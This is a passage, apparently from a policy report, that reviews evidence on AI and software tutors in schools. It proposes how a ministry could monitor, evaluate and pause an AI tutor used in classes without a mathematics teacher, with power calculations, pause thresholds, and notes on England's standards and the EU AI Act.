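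The adult may not need to teach, however. In Uttar Pradesh, Khan Academy began working with government boarding schools in 2022. Despite efforts to promote regular practice, only 44 per cent of registered pupils used the site even once in the first year. Oreopoulos and colleagues then gave 24 randomly chosen schools a "lab-in-charge", an adult whose only job was to make sure pupils practised. Lab-in-charges fixed the internet connection, helped pupils log in, kept two weekly sessions in the timetable, supervised them and checked pupils' progress. Pupils in these schools practised for 47 minutes a week, compared with 7 minutes in 50 schools that had the same software but no lab-in-charge. After 31 weeks they were almost half a standard deviation ahead of pupils in the other schools in mathematics. One of the researchers works for Khan Academy, but the tests were independent and both groups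 had its software.

Programmed instruction fits the claim least well. In first-year algebra at Roanoke, pupils whose teacher was forbidden to help them did about as well as those whose teacher could help, though few teachers took part. The Tennessee case also fits poorly, because pupils there seldom wrote to the AI tutor even with an adult nearby.

The evidence suggests that pupils need an adult who makes sure they do the work, and that some also need one who knows the subject. In Chicago, pupils who had failed algebra passed more often when the supervising adult spent time answering their algebra questions.

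### Pupils who are behind

Pupils who are behind also seem to gain least when left to work alone. They tend to use optional tools less and may learn less from each hour. Oreopoulos and Low cite research showing that better-off families take up optional learning resources more often, and that an hour of practice on Khan Academy appears to help weaker pupils less. The remedial students at San José State fit this pattern, and in Miami-Dade's computer rooms, pupils from poorer families were less likely to finish their courses.

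The result that fits this pattern worst, however, comes from an online algebra course in Columbus County, North Carolina, where even the strongest pupils did worse than expected. Schools therefore cannot safely do without a teacher just by choosing able pupils for an online course. No weak pupils took this course, so the result does not show whether they would have lost less.

The claim also explains too little about what happens when an adult is present. Teachers led every Gemini session in Sierra Leone, but pupils who started behind still gained much less than the others. *Teaching with Gemini* states that better explanations alone will not solve this, and suggests that motivation and difficulties with reading and computers also contribute.

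### Evidence from sellers and promoters

Several cases support the claim that oversight fails when the seller or promoter supplies the evidence. The firm in Texarkana taught pupils the test that decided its pay. President Johnson repeated a claim about Samoan children's progress that nobody had measured. A less obvious version of the problem persists in educational software. Oreopoulos and Low point out that the largest reported effects often come from the small minority of pupils who choose to use a program heavily, which another researcher calls the "5 percent problem".

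But some AI tutor trials contradict this claim. Google tested its own product in Sierra Leone, but it published its analysis plan beforehand and hired an outside company to write and run the tests. The company calculated the scores without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Google also reported that the pupils it most wanted to help had gained the least. The University of Maryland tested its own assistant and published a negative result. A seller can pay for good evidence if it gives up control of the test and commits to publishing the result.

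Oversight also failed where sellers did not supply the evidence. The federal government commissioned separate tests for its contracting experiment, but its haste spoiled the comparison. Ohio paid its largest online school for thousands of pupils before checking whether they were taking part. South Korea put AI textbooks into schools without arranging a comparison that could show what pupils learned. An independent evaluator would have been of little use in these cases without enough time, a fair comparison group and the power to stop payments.

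### Whether AI tutors differ in kind

Most of the earlier technologies could barely respond to a pupil. An AI tutor can hold a conversation, adapt to what a pupil knows and improve from month to month without any effort by the school. If the earlier technologies failed because they could do none of this, their failures are a poor guide to what AI tutors will achieve.

The best evidence for this objection predates language models. Mindspark, an Indian program, tests each pupil and sets exercises at the level the pupil has reached, whatever their grade. Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian published a randomised trial of it in 2019, in which 314 pupils could use it at after-school centres in Delhi. Few educational programmes have matched these pupils' gains in so short a time. *Adapting for scale* (Muralidharan and Singh, 2025) reports that after four and a half months they were ahead of the comparison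 group by 0.37 SD in mathematics and 0.23 SD in Hindi.

The pupils in the Delhi trial had volunteered, so the results may not apply to other pupils. Some of the gain may also have come from extra teaching time, because the comparison group had no after-school lessons. Muralidharan and Singh addressed much of this in a second trial, in 80 government schools in Rajasthan. Half the schools, with about 6,500 pupils, moved a quarter to a half of their weekly mathematics and Hindi lessons to a Mindspark computer room. All pupils in the grades concerned took part, often two to a computer.

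After 18 months, pupils in the Mindspark schools were ahead by 0.22 SD in mathematics and 0.20 SD in Hindi, on tests that used no questions from the program. Pupils in the other schools had gained 0.47 SD and 0.31 SD over the same period, so Mindspark added

0.22 / 0.47 = 47 per cent in mathematics and 0.20 / 0.31 = 65 per cent in Hindi

to what pupils would otherwise have learned. Extra time may explain part of this too. In grades 6 to 8, the Mindspark schools took some periods from other subjects and gave mathematics and Hindi about a quarter more time than the comparison schools did. In the primary grades they added only about 5 per cent, and pupils there still gained 0.15 SD in mathematics and 0.20 SD in Hindi.

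Mindspark probably succeeded because ordinary lessons were far too hard for most pupils. The average eighth-grader in Rajasthan was working at about a fourth-grade level in mathematics, and some were at a second-grade level. A teacher with one textbook cannot teach such a class well. More than 97 per cent of the mathematics questions that Mindspark gave eighth-graders came from lower grades, and pupils who started behind gained as much as the others. However, marks in school exams, which are set at grade level, did not improve.

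Unlike Mindspark, which could adapt but not hold a conversation, language models can converse, and there is some evidence that their writing is good enough to teach with. In the English trial on the Eedi website, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, expert tutors sent 76.4 per cent of the AI's drafts after changing at most one or two characters. Oreopoulos and Low describe another trial, in which human tutors saw suggestions from a language model as they worked. The tutors' pupils' mastery of topics rose by four percentage points, and the pupils of the least experienced tutors gained most, which is encouraging for schools whose staff are weak in a subject.

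Sceptics can reply that many earlier schemes failed for reasons that had little to do with the quality of explanations: pupils did not log in, planners left no time to prepare, nobody knew who was responsible for helping, and officials paid without checking. A machine with better answers would have had the same problems. LA School Report describes a Stanford study in which pupils were supposed to use an AI tutoring program for two 30-minute sessions a week but averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo was ready for a keen pupil who wanted a good tutor, but that "most students don't use it that way".

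The trial in Uttar Pradesh gives this reply its best support, because the software was the same in every school. The lab-in-charges brought pupils about 40 extra minutes of practice a week, or

40 × 31 / 60 = 21 hours

over the whole trial. A gain of almost 0.5 SD works out at a little over 0.02 SD an hour. That is somewhat more than the 0.016 SD an hour that pupils gained with Gemini in Sierra Leone, although these pupils had ordinary practice exercises and no AI tutor. The tests and schools were different, and the lab-in-charges may have helped in ways that the minutes do not capture. Even so, schools can get a large gain by making sure that pupils use software they already have.

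The evidence supports the defenders of AI tutors on adaptation. Mindspark produced gains in ordinary government schools while replacing part of the teachers' lessons, which few earlier technologies did. The evidence supports their case for conversation only in part. An AI tutor can help a pupil who is already talking to it, but in most of the favourable trials the teacher, the website or the researchers had started the conversation. On continual improvement, no trial has yet shown that better models get reluctant pupils to work.

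The sceptics are right about use and staffing. Mindspark, for example, has always relied on an adult to keep the computer room running. But the technology does make a difference, because it can move an eighth-grader back to fourth-grade fractions, which a textbook cannot do. AI tutors differ from earlier machines mainly in what they can do for a pupil who is trying to learn, and so far they have done much less to get pupils to try.

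### Gains that shrink as programmes grow

Most of the impressive results for tutoring come from small programmes. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?*, combined 265 randomised trials of human tutoring, one-to-one or in small groups. The average gain was 0.42 SD, but it fell steeply with the number of pupils who were offered tutoring:

| Pupils offered tutoring | Average gain |
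|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 0.55 SD |
| 100–399 | 0.32 SD |
| 400–999 | 0.25 SD |
| 1,000 or more | 0.14 SD |

For American programmes judged by standardised tests, the averages for the two largest groups were 0.21 and 0.16 SD. These would still be good results for a whole school district. But the figures for the largest programmes are uncertain because only nine of the trials offered tutoring to 1,000 pupils or more.

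Some of the decline may not be real. Small programmes often pick pupils with similar scores, which inflates gains measured in standard deviations. Researchers may also be less likely to publish small trials that find no effect, though Kraft and colleagues found mixed evidence of this.

Other causes also contributed to the decline. Programmes with more than 1,000 pupils planned an average of 27 hours of tutoring, compared with 39 hours in those with 100 to 399, and large programmes were less likely to offer one-to-one sessions. Such differences, along with differences in how the studies were done, account for about 30 per cent of the decline. Small programmes also served more pupils from poor families and more who were still learning English, and these pupils may have had more to gain.

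The quality of the work can slip as well. *Why Hasn't Tutoring Been More Effective?* (Schwartz, 2025) describes an American district that offered mathematics tutoring to about 1,000 kindergartners. On average they received 36 per cent of the recommended sessions. Almost half of those meant to have tutoring got none, because administrators had not told teachers which pupils were in the programme. Overall the tutoring did not raise achievement, but pupils who received at least half of their sessions began to make gains.

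National programmes have done worse still. Kraft and colleagues cite an official evaluation of England's National Tutoring Programme, which paid for human tutors after the pandemic. In its third year, the programme raised primary pupils' scores by 0.06 SD in mathematics and 0.03 SD in English, and had no effect on pupils in Years 10 and 11. The evaluation compared similar pupils without randomising them, so it may have missed some benefit. But its results are a more realistic guide to England's AI tutoring plan than the government's figure of five months' progress.

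Software avoids one cause of this decline, the difficulty of finding a hundred tutors as good as the first ten, because every school can use an identical copy of a program. Mindspark's gains still shrank in the larger Rajasthan scheme. In the first four to five months, pupils there gained 0.15 SD in mathematics and 0.11 SD in Hindi, a little under half of what pupils in Delhi had gained in the same time. Besides being larger, the Rajasthan scheme replaced lessons where the Delhi centres had added them, and taught all pupils instead of volunteers. It was still better value, costing about $41 a pupil in its first year, compared with $180 a year in Delhi.

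Rajasthan's third year shows how a cheaper version can lose some of the benefit. Each school had employed a local assistant to look after the computers and help pupils log in. To save money, the organisers had three or four schools share one assistant, and pupils' use of Mindspark fell by about half. The organisers saw this in the program's records and worked with the schools. Use recovered within a few months, but over the year it was still about 15 per cent lower. Muralidharan and Singh estimate that the yearly gain fell from 0.14 to 0.10 SD in mathematics and from 0.12 to 0.07 SD in Hindi, though chance could explain drops of that size. Pupils seemed to learn as much per hour as before, which suggests that the main problem was the lost hours.

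By 2024–25 Mindspark had spread to 2,217 government schools with more than 266,000 pupils, and some recent versions have the equivalent of one assistant for every eight schools. Muralidharan and Singh suggest using pupils' hours on the program to forecast how much they will learn. These forecasts worked when one assistant covered three or four schools, but they could fail with fewer assistants if pupils spend the same hours on the program while paying less attention.

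## How to monitor AI tutors across a school system

A school system that gives an AI tutor to classes without a mathematics teacher needs to notice problems and respond to them, as the organisers in Rajasthan did when pupils' use of Mindspark fell. A mathematics teacher would see that some pupils had stopped working and that others were learning a wrong method. A supervising adult who knows little mathematics would probably notice only the pupils who had stopped working, so someone outside the classroom has to check whether pupils are learning wrong methods.

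### The checks and who should make them

Each check in this table is based on a weakness in one of the earlier schemes. The times are rough estimates for one class over a 36-week school year.

| Check | Earlier weakness | Who does it | Cost to school staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests at the start and end of each year, without the tool | No baseline in American Samoa | An exam board or outside testing company | 2 hours a year |
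| Actual use, by pupil group | Officials in India counted enrolments | The ministry, from the supplier's records | 5 minutes a week |
| What the supervising adult does | Some adults in Chicago taught mathematics and others hardly did | Visiting mathematics teachers, twice a year | 5 minutes a week to keep a short record |
| Access to the supplier's logs, written into the contract | San José's data came too late to help anyone | The ministry's purchasing office | None |
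| An evaluator with no stake in the result | A promoter of television evaluated El Salvador's scheme | A university team chosen by the state auditor | One short interview a year |
| Notice of model changes | Google changed models during the Sierra Leone trial | The supplier, 30 days ahead | A few minutes each time |
| Reports of harm | Students in San José often did not know where to get help | The school's child-protection lead, then a national office | About 10 minutes a report |
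| A date for filling or reviewing the vacant post | Mexico's stopgap became permanent | The head teacher and the district | An hour a term for the head |
| Thresholds for pausing | England published a launch date but no stopping rule | The ministry, in public, before the start | None until a pause |

The supervising adult would spend about 9 hours a year on monitoring: 2 on tests, 6 on the weekly tasks and perhaps 1 on everything else. That averages 15 minutes per school week, and the school system should pay for the time.

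The tests should include questions from earlier grades, since exams set at grade level can miss real gains, as they did in Rajasthan.

Average use can hide pupils who do nothing. *Research on AI Tutoring* (2026), a summary from Stanford University's National Student Support Accelerator, cites a study in which 40 to 47 per cent of pupils never logged in. If half a class works for an hour a week and the other half not at all, the average is a respectable 30 minutes. The ministry should break the figures down by starting score, family income, sex and home language, and count the problems pupils try as well as the minutes they spend. Each school needs a simpler weekly list naming the pupils who did little or nothing.

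The contract should require the supplier to give the ministry every conversation within a month, with codes in place of pupils' names and the model version marked on each message. The ministry should keep its own copy in case the supplier fails, as AllHere did in Los Angeles. The accelerator advises schools to sign data agreements before using any AI tutor. A ministry also has far more bargaining power at that point than after a thousand schools depend on the product.

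An AI tutor makes it easier to leave a teaching post empty, so after one school year the district should have to show that it advertised the job and what it offered. If nobody suitable applied, it could raise the pay or share a teacher with a neighbouring school. The salary it saves in the meantime should go towards recruitment, since otherwise the district would save money by leaving posts empty.

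### A worked example with 1,000 schools

Suppose 1,000 schools in one country have no mathematics teacher, and about 60 pupils in each would use an AI tutor. In the first year, the ministry picks 200 of these schools at random. Half of them start using the tutor, and the other half keep their existing cover. An outside company tests 30 pupils in each of the 200 schools at the start and end of the year.

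The ministry needs to know how small an effect such a comparison could reliably detect. For two equal groups of schools, the usual formula is

smallest detectable effect = 2.8 × √[(4 / J) × (1 − R²) × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)].

J is the total number of schools and n is the number of pupils tested in each. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and ρ is the share of the variance in scores that lies between schools rather than between pupils in the same school. R² is the share of the variance that the baseline test explains, assumed to be the same between schools as within them. The factor 2.8 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size, with a 5 per cent risk of detecting one when the tutor has no effect.

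If 15 per cent of the variance lies between schools and the baseline test explains 60 per cent, the result is

2.8 × √[(4 / 200) × 0.4 × (0.15 + 0.85 / 30)] = 0.11 SD.

Testing more pupils in each school hardly helps. With 60 pupils instead of 30, the figure falls only to 0.10 SD. More schools help much more. To detect an effect of 0.05 SD, the ministry would need

2.8² × 4 × 0.4 × (0.15 + 0.85 / 30) / 0.05² = 895,

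or about 900 schools.

That is also the number of schools still without the tutor after the first year. If the first results are acceptable, the ministry can randomly choose 450 of them to start in the second year and compare them with the other 450, which start in the third. Schools that find a mathematics teacher in the meantime should stay in the comparison, because leaving them out could make the two groups differ. If the country already tests all its pupils, the ministry can also compare the 100 schools that start in the first year with all 900 others. This lowers the smallest detectable effect from 0.11 to 0.08 SD without putting the tutor in more schools.

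Harm to small groups of pupils is much harder to detect. Suppose that 40 of the first 200 schools teach in a minority language, and that half of these start with the tutor. The smallest reliably detectable effect among them is 0.24 SD. If the tutor lowered their pupils' scores by 0.10 SD, a serious loss, the comparison would miss it nearly 80 per cent of the time. For a group with only three tested pupils in every school, the smallest detectable effect would be somewhat lower, at 0.16 SD, because the group is spread over all 200 schools. A finding of "no significant difference" for a small group is therefore weak evidence that the tutor is not harming them. The evaluator should publish the range of plausible effects for each group and combine several years of results, and the ministry should look more closely at how these pupils use the tutor and at their conversations with it.

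Low use can hide a good tool in the same way. If 15 per cent of pupils use the tutor as recommended and gain 0.26 SD, as in Sierra Leone, and the rest neither gain nor lose, the average effect is

0.15 × 0.26 = 0.04 SD.

The first year's comparison would probably miss this. Detecting it reliably would take about 1,400 schools, more than the country has in this position. From test scores alone, the ministry could not tell a useless tutor from a useful one that few pupils opened. Usage records would help it decide whether to change the tutor or the supervision.

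### Faults special to AI tutors

An AI tutor can make a mistake in one pupil's conversation that never appears in another's, whereas a mistake in a textbook is in every copy, where one careful reader can find it. Tests by adults before the launch may also make the tutor look better than it is.

Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026), in *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, tested a voice tutor that could see pupils' screens as they learned to program. A researcher first tried it on 24 typical mistakes in a quiet room. When there was an error to discuss, the tutor failed to address it in 15.7 per cent of its replies. Then 23 German pupils in grades 5 and 6 used it in class, and the share rose to 61.5 per cent. The children spoke in short phrases, with a median of six words, while the researcher had described each problem clearly. Google had also replaced the model between the two tests, so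 the difference may not be due entirely to the children.

The tutor sounded natural in 98 per cent of its replies to the children but made a central factual error in 17 per cent. A video had warned the children that the tutor could be wrong, yet 9 of the 23 said its answers were always correct. The model dates from 2025, and newer ones should make fewer errors. A ministry should still test a tutor with children before relying on results from tests with adults.

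Pupils who are already struggling may meet more of the errors. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, a study of AI feedback on statistics exams, found errors in 7 per cent of 2,389 pieces of feedback. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) also separates feedback on right and wrong answers. From its figures, the error rate was about 2.6 per cent when the student's answer was right and

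137 / 1,238 = 11 per cent

when it was wrong. A student who gets most questions wrong would therefore see several times as many faulty explanations as one who gets most of them right. Such students are also less able to spot them. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) makes this point about computer science courses and doubts that a printed warning does much good.

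Some tutors also give answers away. In *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined 900 conversations between users, mostly college students, and 35 chatbots that their teachers had set up. They found incorrect content in 10.1 per cent of conversations and answers given too early in 8.6 per cent. But one chatbot accounted for roughly 61 of the 77 conversations with early answers, giving them in about 54 per cent of its 113 conversations. An average over all schools could hide a fault like that, so the ministry should look at each school's settings separately.

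Fixing one fault can make another worse. When Liu and colleagues added instructions to correct the six most common faults, the average number of those faults per conversation fell by 65 per cent, but the rate of early answers rose from 6.0 to 9.8 per cent. Chance could explain that rise, since each group had only 100 conversations, but it is still a good reason to repeat every test after a change, not just the test for the fault the supplier meant to fix.

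Feedback may also change with the information a model is given about a pupil. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, had four language models comment on the same 600 eighth-grade essays, changing only the description of the writer. When the prompt described the pupil as being of certain races, having a learning disability or still learning English, the models often gave more praise and less useful criticism. A pupil whose weak paragraph is praised has no reason to rewrite it or to complain, so this kind of bias is easy to miss.

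Explicit labels for a pupil's race or sex had larger and more consistent effects than names that suggested them, so the obvious precaution is to keep such labels out of the tutor's instructions unless they serve a clear purpose. The models are old now, and essay feedback may not be a good guide to mathematics, where an answer is usually right or wrong. But a ministry can easily copy Tan and colleagues' method by sending the same piece of work to each new model under different descriptions of the pupil and comparing the replies. It should also test the same mathematical mistake in each language that pupils use.

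There is less evidence of pupils relying emotionally on school tutors. In the German lessons, some children asked the tutor about its family or told it they disliked it, but this is ordinary curiosity, not a sign of attachment. Attachment may be more likely in a pupil who spends a year with a patient tutor and a series of substitute teachers. The ministry should look for long conversations unrelated to mathematics, late-night use and pupils who confide in the tutor instead of an adult. Someone who knows the child should then decide whether anything is wrong.

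### Reading the conversations

Some faults are rare but serious, such as a tutor that responds badly when a child describes abuse. Suppose that one happens in 1 conversation in 10,000. If staff read N conversations chosen at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one case is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N.

This reaches 95 per cent when N is about 30,000. Reading that many at two minutes each would take one person 1,000 hours, or more than half a year's work.

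The effort is easier to justify once the number of conversations is clear. If 60 pupils in each of the first 100 schools talk to the tutor twice a week for 30 weeks, they have 360,000 conversations, about 36 of which would contain the fault. In all 1,000 schools there would be about 360 cases a year. A smaller sample can easily contain none. In the English trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, tutors found no harmful content and only five factual errors in 3,617 messages drafted by an AI model. But afterwards they systematically reviewed only the 926 drafts that they had changed. An error in a message that a tutor had approved unchanged would not be in the count. Even if all 3,617 had been reviewed without finding anything harmful, the true rate could plausibly be as high as

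3 / 3,617, or about 1 in 1,200.

Reviewers also miss things, especially when a system is usually right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this automation bias, in which people rely too much on a machine and overlook problems that it does not flag. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) cites an experiment in which people with a very reliable automated aid missed 55 per cent of the events that it failed to report. That task was different from reading a child's chat, but if reviewers overlooked half of the faults, they would need to read about 60,000 conversations to have the same chance of finding one. The evaluator can measure how much reviewers miss by mixing conversations with known faults into the ones they read. Reviewers should work in short sessions and know enough mathematics to recognise a wrong method.

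Another AI model can do much of the reading. Liu and colleagues used one to look for 29 kinds of fault, and checked it against labels that two people had agreed on for 45 conversations. The model's agreement with those labels was 0.85, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.71 between the two people when they worked separately. This is encouraging for common faults, but 45 conversations are far too few to show whether a model can find a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. It is sensible to have a model from a different supplier read every conversation, and have people read the ones it flags and a random sample of the rest.

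A qualified tutor could instead approve each message before the pupil sees it, as in the English trial. But this saves little money. From a small simulation in which tutors played the pupils, the researchers estimated a cost of £0.86 a session, compared with £1.00 for a human tutor alone. Approving messages also requires the mathematics specialists that the schools cannot find, although one working remotely could serve several schools.

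### When to pause

The ministry should publish its thresholds before the first school starts. In the invented country they might look like this:

| Signal | Threshold | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores after the first year | An estimated loss of more than 0.07 SD | The tutor stops replacing lessons in all 100 schools |
| Test scores after the first year | An estimated loss of 0.03 to 0.07 SD | No new schools start |
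| Use in one school | Fewer than half the pupils reach the agreed weekly time for four weeks | A visit, then a remote or visiting teacher if four more weeks bring no improvement |
| Wrong explanations | At least 5 in a random sample of 200 conversations, two weeks in a row | The supplier returns to the previous model version |
| Serious harm | One confirmed case caused by the tutor | The feature goes off everywhere that day |
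| Missing logs | The supplier is 14 days late | Payment stops and no new schools start |

The limits for test scores are based on the size of the first stage. With 200 schools, the margin of error is about ±0.07 SD. An estimated loss larger than that is unlikely to be due to chance. If the estimate is better than −0.03 SD, a true loss of more than 0.10 SD is unlikely. Passing this test allows a larger trial but does not show that the tutor works. The margin of error is about half as large after the second stage, and the ministry should then require a clear gain before making the tutor permanent.

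The rule about wrong explanations requires two bad weeks in a row because one can happen by chance. If 1 per cent of conversations normally contain a wrong explanation, a weekly sample of 200 will have five or more about once in 19 weeks. Two such weeks in a row would happen only about once in 360 pairs of weeks. If a new model raised the rate to 4 per cent, the rule would catch it within two weeks about 80 per cent of the time.

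Pausing an AI tutor is harder when it provides the whole lesson, so the ministry would need a replacement ready before the programme starts, such as four weeks of printed lessons and a list of remote teachers who could take over. Without one, officials would face strong pressure to ignore their own thresholds for pausing.

### Standards in England and rules in the European Union

England already asks suppliers for several of these checks. The Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards last updated in January 2026, calls for products to log what pupils type and what they get back, alert staff to signs of abuse or distress, and report how long each pupil uses them. Under the standards, suppliers should also test new versions before release and have a formal complaints procedure. A tutor should start with hints and show a full solution only after the pupil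 has made a genuine attempt. It should not present itself as a person or a friend, and it should report worrying signs of emotional dependence to the school's child-protection lead.

The Department for Education's standards on emotional dependence go further than most of the evidence supports, which is reasonable because waiting for proof would mean waiting for children to be harmed. The standards are weaker on learning. They call for "robust and transparent evidence" for suppliers' claims, but do not require an independent test of pupils, an evaluator with no stake in the result or a maximum rate of wrong explanations. Suppliers must test a new model but need not tell schools when they introduce it. The standards are guidance, not law, so a ministry that wants to enforce them should copy them into its contract.

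They also assume that pupils have a teacher. A product should remind pupils to consider asking a classmate or teacher, and teachers should review its reports. Olivia Bailey, an education minister, said in a parliamentary answer that the department's policy on AI "emphasises that AI should enhance not replace high quality teaching" (Bailey, 2026, *Schools*). The aim is sound, but it gives a school with no mathematics teacher little guidance about who should read the reports.

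The European Union's AI Act regulates AI in education by use. The current text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, lists four uses as high-risk: deciding admissions, evaluating what pupils have learned, deciding the level of education they should get, and watching for cheating in tests. High-risk systems must meet extra requirements, including record-keeping and human oversight.

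These requirements would probably not apply to an ordinary AI tutor. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat tutoring systems that give feedback during learning as high-risk only if a teacher uses their reports to help decide pupils' grades. This is most likely to happen in a class without a mathematics teacher, where the supervising adult may have no other basis for a mark. A tutor used as a substitute for a teacher could therefore face stricter rules than the same product used as a supplement.

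It is not settled which AI tutors count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act covers evaluation of learning outcomes "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process", which seems to describe any tutor that picks the next exercise from a pupil's results. The European Commission reads this more narrowly and counts only evaluation that affects grades or a pupil's path through education. It plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software.

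The high-risk requirements for education will also not apply until 2 December 2027. The amendments that postponed them from August 2026 took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that products already on the market by December 2027 are covered only if the supplier substantially modifies them later, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A state school could therefore use a tutor for several years before the requirements apply. Even then, a ministry could not use them to find out whether pupils had learned any mathematics.

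The EU's AI Act already bans systems that infer pupils' emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A voice tutor that judged from a child's tone whether the child was bored would probably break this rule, even if the information were useful. Under England's standards, however, products should look for negative emotion in what pupils write. A supplier that sells in both places would need to keep its safety alerts separate from any attempt to read pupils' moods for teaching.

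### Pupils who have to wait

Staggering the rollout to get a sound evaluation delays help for pupils who have no teacher now. In the worked example, 900 schools wait at least a year, and 450 of them wait two. A child who is 14 when the scheme starts may leave school before the tutor arrives.

The ministry can collect usage records, visit classes and take reports of harm from the first day, however many schools take part. Only the comparison between schools with and without AI tutors requires some schools to wait. Many would wait anyway, because no school system can train a thousand supervising adults and repair a thousand internet connections in one summer. When places are limited, a lottery is at least as fair as choosing the schools with the keenest head teachers.

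If the system could start everywhere at once, starting with 100 schools would be needlessly slow on statistical grounds. Starting with 500 schools chosen by lot, and comparing them with the other 500, would detect an effect of about 0.05 SD in the first year. It would also give five times as many pupils the tutor immediately, and nobody would wait more than a year. But a harmful tutor would reach five times as many children before the results came in. No trial has yet tested an AI tutor in classes without a qualified teacher, so a small first stage is safer. After a good trial elsewhere, the larger start would be better.

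Schools waiting for the AI tutor should get some help in the meantime, such as ordinary practice software and an adult to make sure pupils use it, a combination that produced large gains in Uttar Pradesh. The trial would then compare the AI tutor with supervised practice instead of with a succession of substitute teachers, which is arguably a more useful comparison for a minister deciding what to buy. Pupils in their last year of school could start using the AI tutor at once, outside the lottery, because they cannot benefit later.

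In an emergency, such as a war that has driven away most of a region's teachers, even a one-year wait may be indefensible. The ministry could then start the tutor everywhere and use the lottery to decide something else, such as which schools get a trained assistant or which get a new model first. It could still learn how to run the tutor better, though not how the tutor compares with having none.
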